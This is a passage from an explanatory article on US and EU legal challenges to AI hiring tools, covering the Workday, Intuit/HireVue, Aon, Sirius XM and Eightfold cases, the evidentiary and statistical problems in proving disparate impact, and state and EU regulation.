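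The plaintiffs then changed their argument. In their new complaint, they allege that the tools can pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that look like treatment and recovery. By their account, a gap in employment can serve as a proxy for cancer, so the software doesn't need to identify the disease itself.

Lin allowed this claim to proceed on 22 June. But *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that the dispute was mainly about whether the new allegations went beyond the changes she had permitted. She has not found that Workday's tools penalise gaps, and research on whether other models do so is inconclusive. In the same order, she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California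 headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

### What a disparate-impact claimant has to show

A claimant must show three things:

1. A practice has a significant disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The practice is a specific one that the claimant can identify.
3. The practice causes the disparity.

Under Title VII and the disability law, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Under the age law it has an easier defence, that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

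Nothing in the list requires proof that the training data was biased. A claimant who shows that a tool causes too many older people to be rejected does not have to explain where the tool learned to do this. Title VII also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A victory for Mobley would therefore not necessarily settle whether biased data was the cause.

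In 2024, allegations about biased training data helped Mobley by making it more plausible that a faulty tool explained his rejections. Judge Lin also accepted Amazon's abandoned tool and published research on biased algorithms as support. At trial, Mobley will need evidence about Workday.

Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because he sent much the same career history each time. Anything in it that put employers off, fairly or unfairly, would count against him repeatedly. Lin compared the rejections to more than 100 qualified applicants like Mobley all failing at one employer, but different applicants would have different strengths and weaknesses, which would partly average out.

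The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received 356 million applications through the recruiting software in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance, the probability of 100 in a row without an offer would be less than 1 in 2,000. If the jobs he wanted were more competitive and his chance was 2% for each, the probability would be about 13%, and such a streak would be common among millions of applicants.

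The speed of some rejections is also ambiguous evidence. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. This suggests that no person read his application, but not that a learned model rejected it. The employer might have set a rule to reject anyone without a particular licence, in which case Workday's position would be closer to that of the spreadsheet maker.

Better evidence would compare employers that turned on a feature with those that did not. Suppose that employers without it interview 6% of applicants under 40 and 5% of older ones, while similar employers with it interview 6% and 3%. The older group's impact ratio is 0.83 without the feature and 0.50 with it, which would be strong evidence against the feature if enough people applied. But older applicants could not detect this difference from their own results, because they would be rejected or hear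 nothing 95% of the time without the feature and 97% of the time with it.

Workday used this problem against the plaintiffs in its filings of 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison weakens the individual stories, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect. To judge that, a court would need the rates of these outcomes in each group.

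### Who holds the evidence

To calculate those rates, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, which applications the software scored, what the scores were, which group each applicant belonged to and what the employer then did. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs tried to get such records and mostly failed. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

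She also ruled that attorney-client privilege covers the data from Workday's bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit, so it can still tell the public that it tests its products rigorously, as it did in a Reuters story published by Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

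For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. If companies do this, claimants will often lack the test results most useful to them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume access to such evidence when they argue that software is easier to inspect than people. The plaintiffs did win one point when Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because the company hires with the same AI tools.

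Age is a particular difficulty because the data the plaintiffs have obtained do not include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years might serve as a substitute when notifying people. Workday, the opposing party, says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, it is a serious weakness, since causation is one of the three things the plaintiffs must prove. However, a judge deciding whether to allow a class action mainly considers whether the claims can be decided together, not whether the plaintiffs have already proved them.

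Workday argues that the court would have to examine each job separately, because each customer configures the features differently and employers make the decisions. The plaintiffs need to show a common effect across employers, and Lin said in 2025 that a net effect could be enough even if some employers showed none. But gaps in particular positions can disappear in an overall ratio, as they did in the pymetrics records, so pooling employers for a class action could hide the disparities the plaintiffs are looking for.

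Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027. She has to decide whether to allow class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and whether to break up the age collective. If she breaks it up, the 15,000 people who joined it could only sue individually.

### An interview in a deaf accent, and a personality test

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed in March 2025 with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency, concerns D.K., an Indigenous and deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for the software company Intuit for several years, with good feedback and annual bonuses, and applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit had her complete an automated video interview supplied by HireVue.

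The legal organisation Public Justice says on its page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* that HireVue's software transcribes applicants' recorded answers and transcribes accented speech badly. An applicant who says that she "resolved a billing dispute" gets no credit for it if the software transcribes those words wrongly. A likely cause of such errors is that few of the recordings used to train the software featured deaf speakers, but D.K. does not need to prove this. She could have a valid claim simply because the interview was not accessible to her.

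Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports that the complainant says parts of the interview had no subtitles and that Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person. After her rejection, she allegedly received AI-generated feedback telling her to "practice active listening". Intuit and HireVue denied the claims, and HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used an AI-backed assessment in this interview. If he is right, no biased score could have cost her the promotion, though the complaint about captions would remain. Apart from the feedback, the complaint is about transcription and scoring, not generative AI.

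In May 2024 the ACLU filed a less usual kind of complaint against Aon, another supplier of hiring assessments. It asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, to investigate Aon for advertising its products as free of bias. The products include a personality questionnaire, an AI-scored video interview and a set of cognitive games. The ACLU alleges that the questionnaire includes questions about traits closely related to autism and to conditions such as depression, and that the games produce racial disparities. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines.

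If the ACLU is right about the questionnaire, biased training data may again not be the main problem. A test that gives marks for being outgoing will disadvantage some autistic people even if its designers chose every question by hand. Whether that is lawful depends on whether the job requires an outgoing person.

### Suing the employer, and suing over the file

Arshon Harper, a Black information technology worker, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025. He says he applied for about 150 jobs there and got one interview and no offers. He blames AI in an applicant tracking system made by iCIMS, which he says used details such as postcode, education and employment history as proxies for race. He alleges both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The complaint describes software that scores applicants, not a generative model.

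Harper sued the employer, so he avoids the argument about who counts as an agent, and one company should hold all the relevant records. He still has the same statistical problem as Mobley, because his 150 applications all came from one person and are not independent tests of the system. He would need to show how the system treated other applicants.

The suit against Eightfold, filed in California in January 2026, was brought under consumer-report law, not discrimination law. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs say the company used AI to build reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, collecting personal information from unverified sources and ranking people by their "likelihood of success". They cite laws including the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people rights over files that others use to judge them for credit or work. Eightfold denies the claims.

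The plaintiffs do not have to show that any group received worse scores or that a particular kind of AI produced them. If they win, applicants might gain the right to see such reports and dispute mistakes. Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to find out which applicants the software scored. A right to see the report would at least let applicants learn that they had been scored, though it would not reveal other people's scores.

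### Enforcement in the United States since 2025

The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its remaining disparate-impact charges. The order cannot repeal statutes, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Private claimants can still sue, but they now have to fund their cases and gather evidence without the agency's help.

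Disparate treatment remains a federal priority, including against men or white people. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. An employer whose LLM favours women or Black applicants, as many models did in experiments, could therefore face a claim from a rejected man or white applicant. None of the cases described here involves such a claim.

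Several states have passed their own rules. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which should help claimants who need data. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI for such decisions.

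Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that, from the end of June, the law would require employers to take "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk AI. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws, and a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court.

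### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk if they target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Their developers must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures to prevent and correct them, and make sure the data sufficiently represent the people concerned. The Act also lets developers process sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system.

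The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned most systems that infer emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The duties for high-risk hiring systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

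Older European law already lets courts take an employer's secrecy into account. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired or why. But it also held that an employer's refusal to provide any information can be one of the facts from which a court may presume discrimination, which the employer must then disprove.
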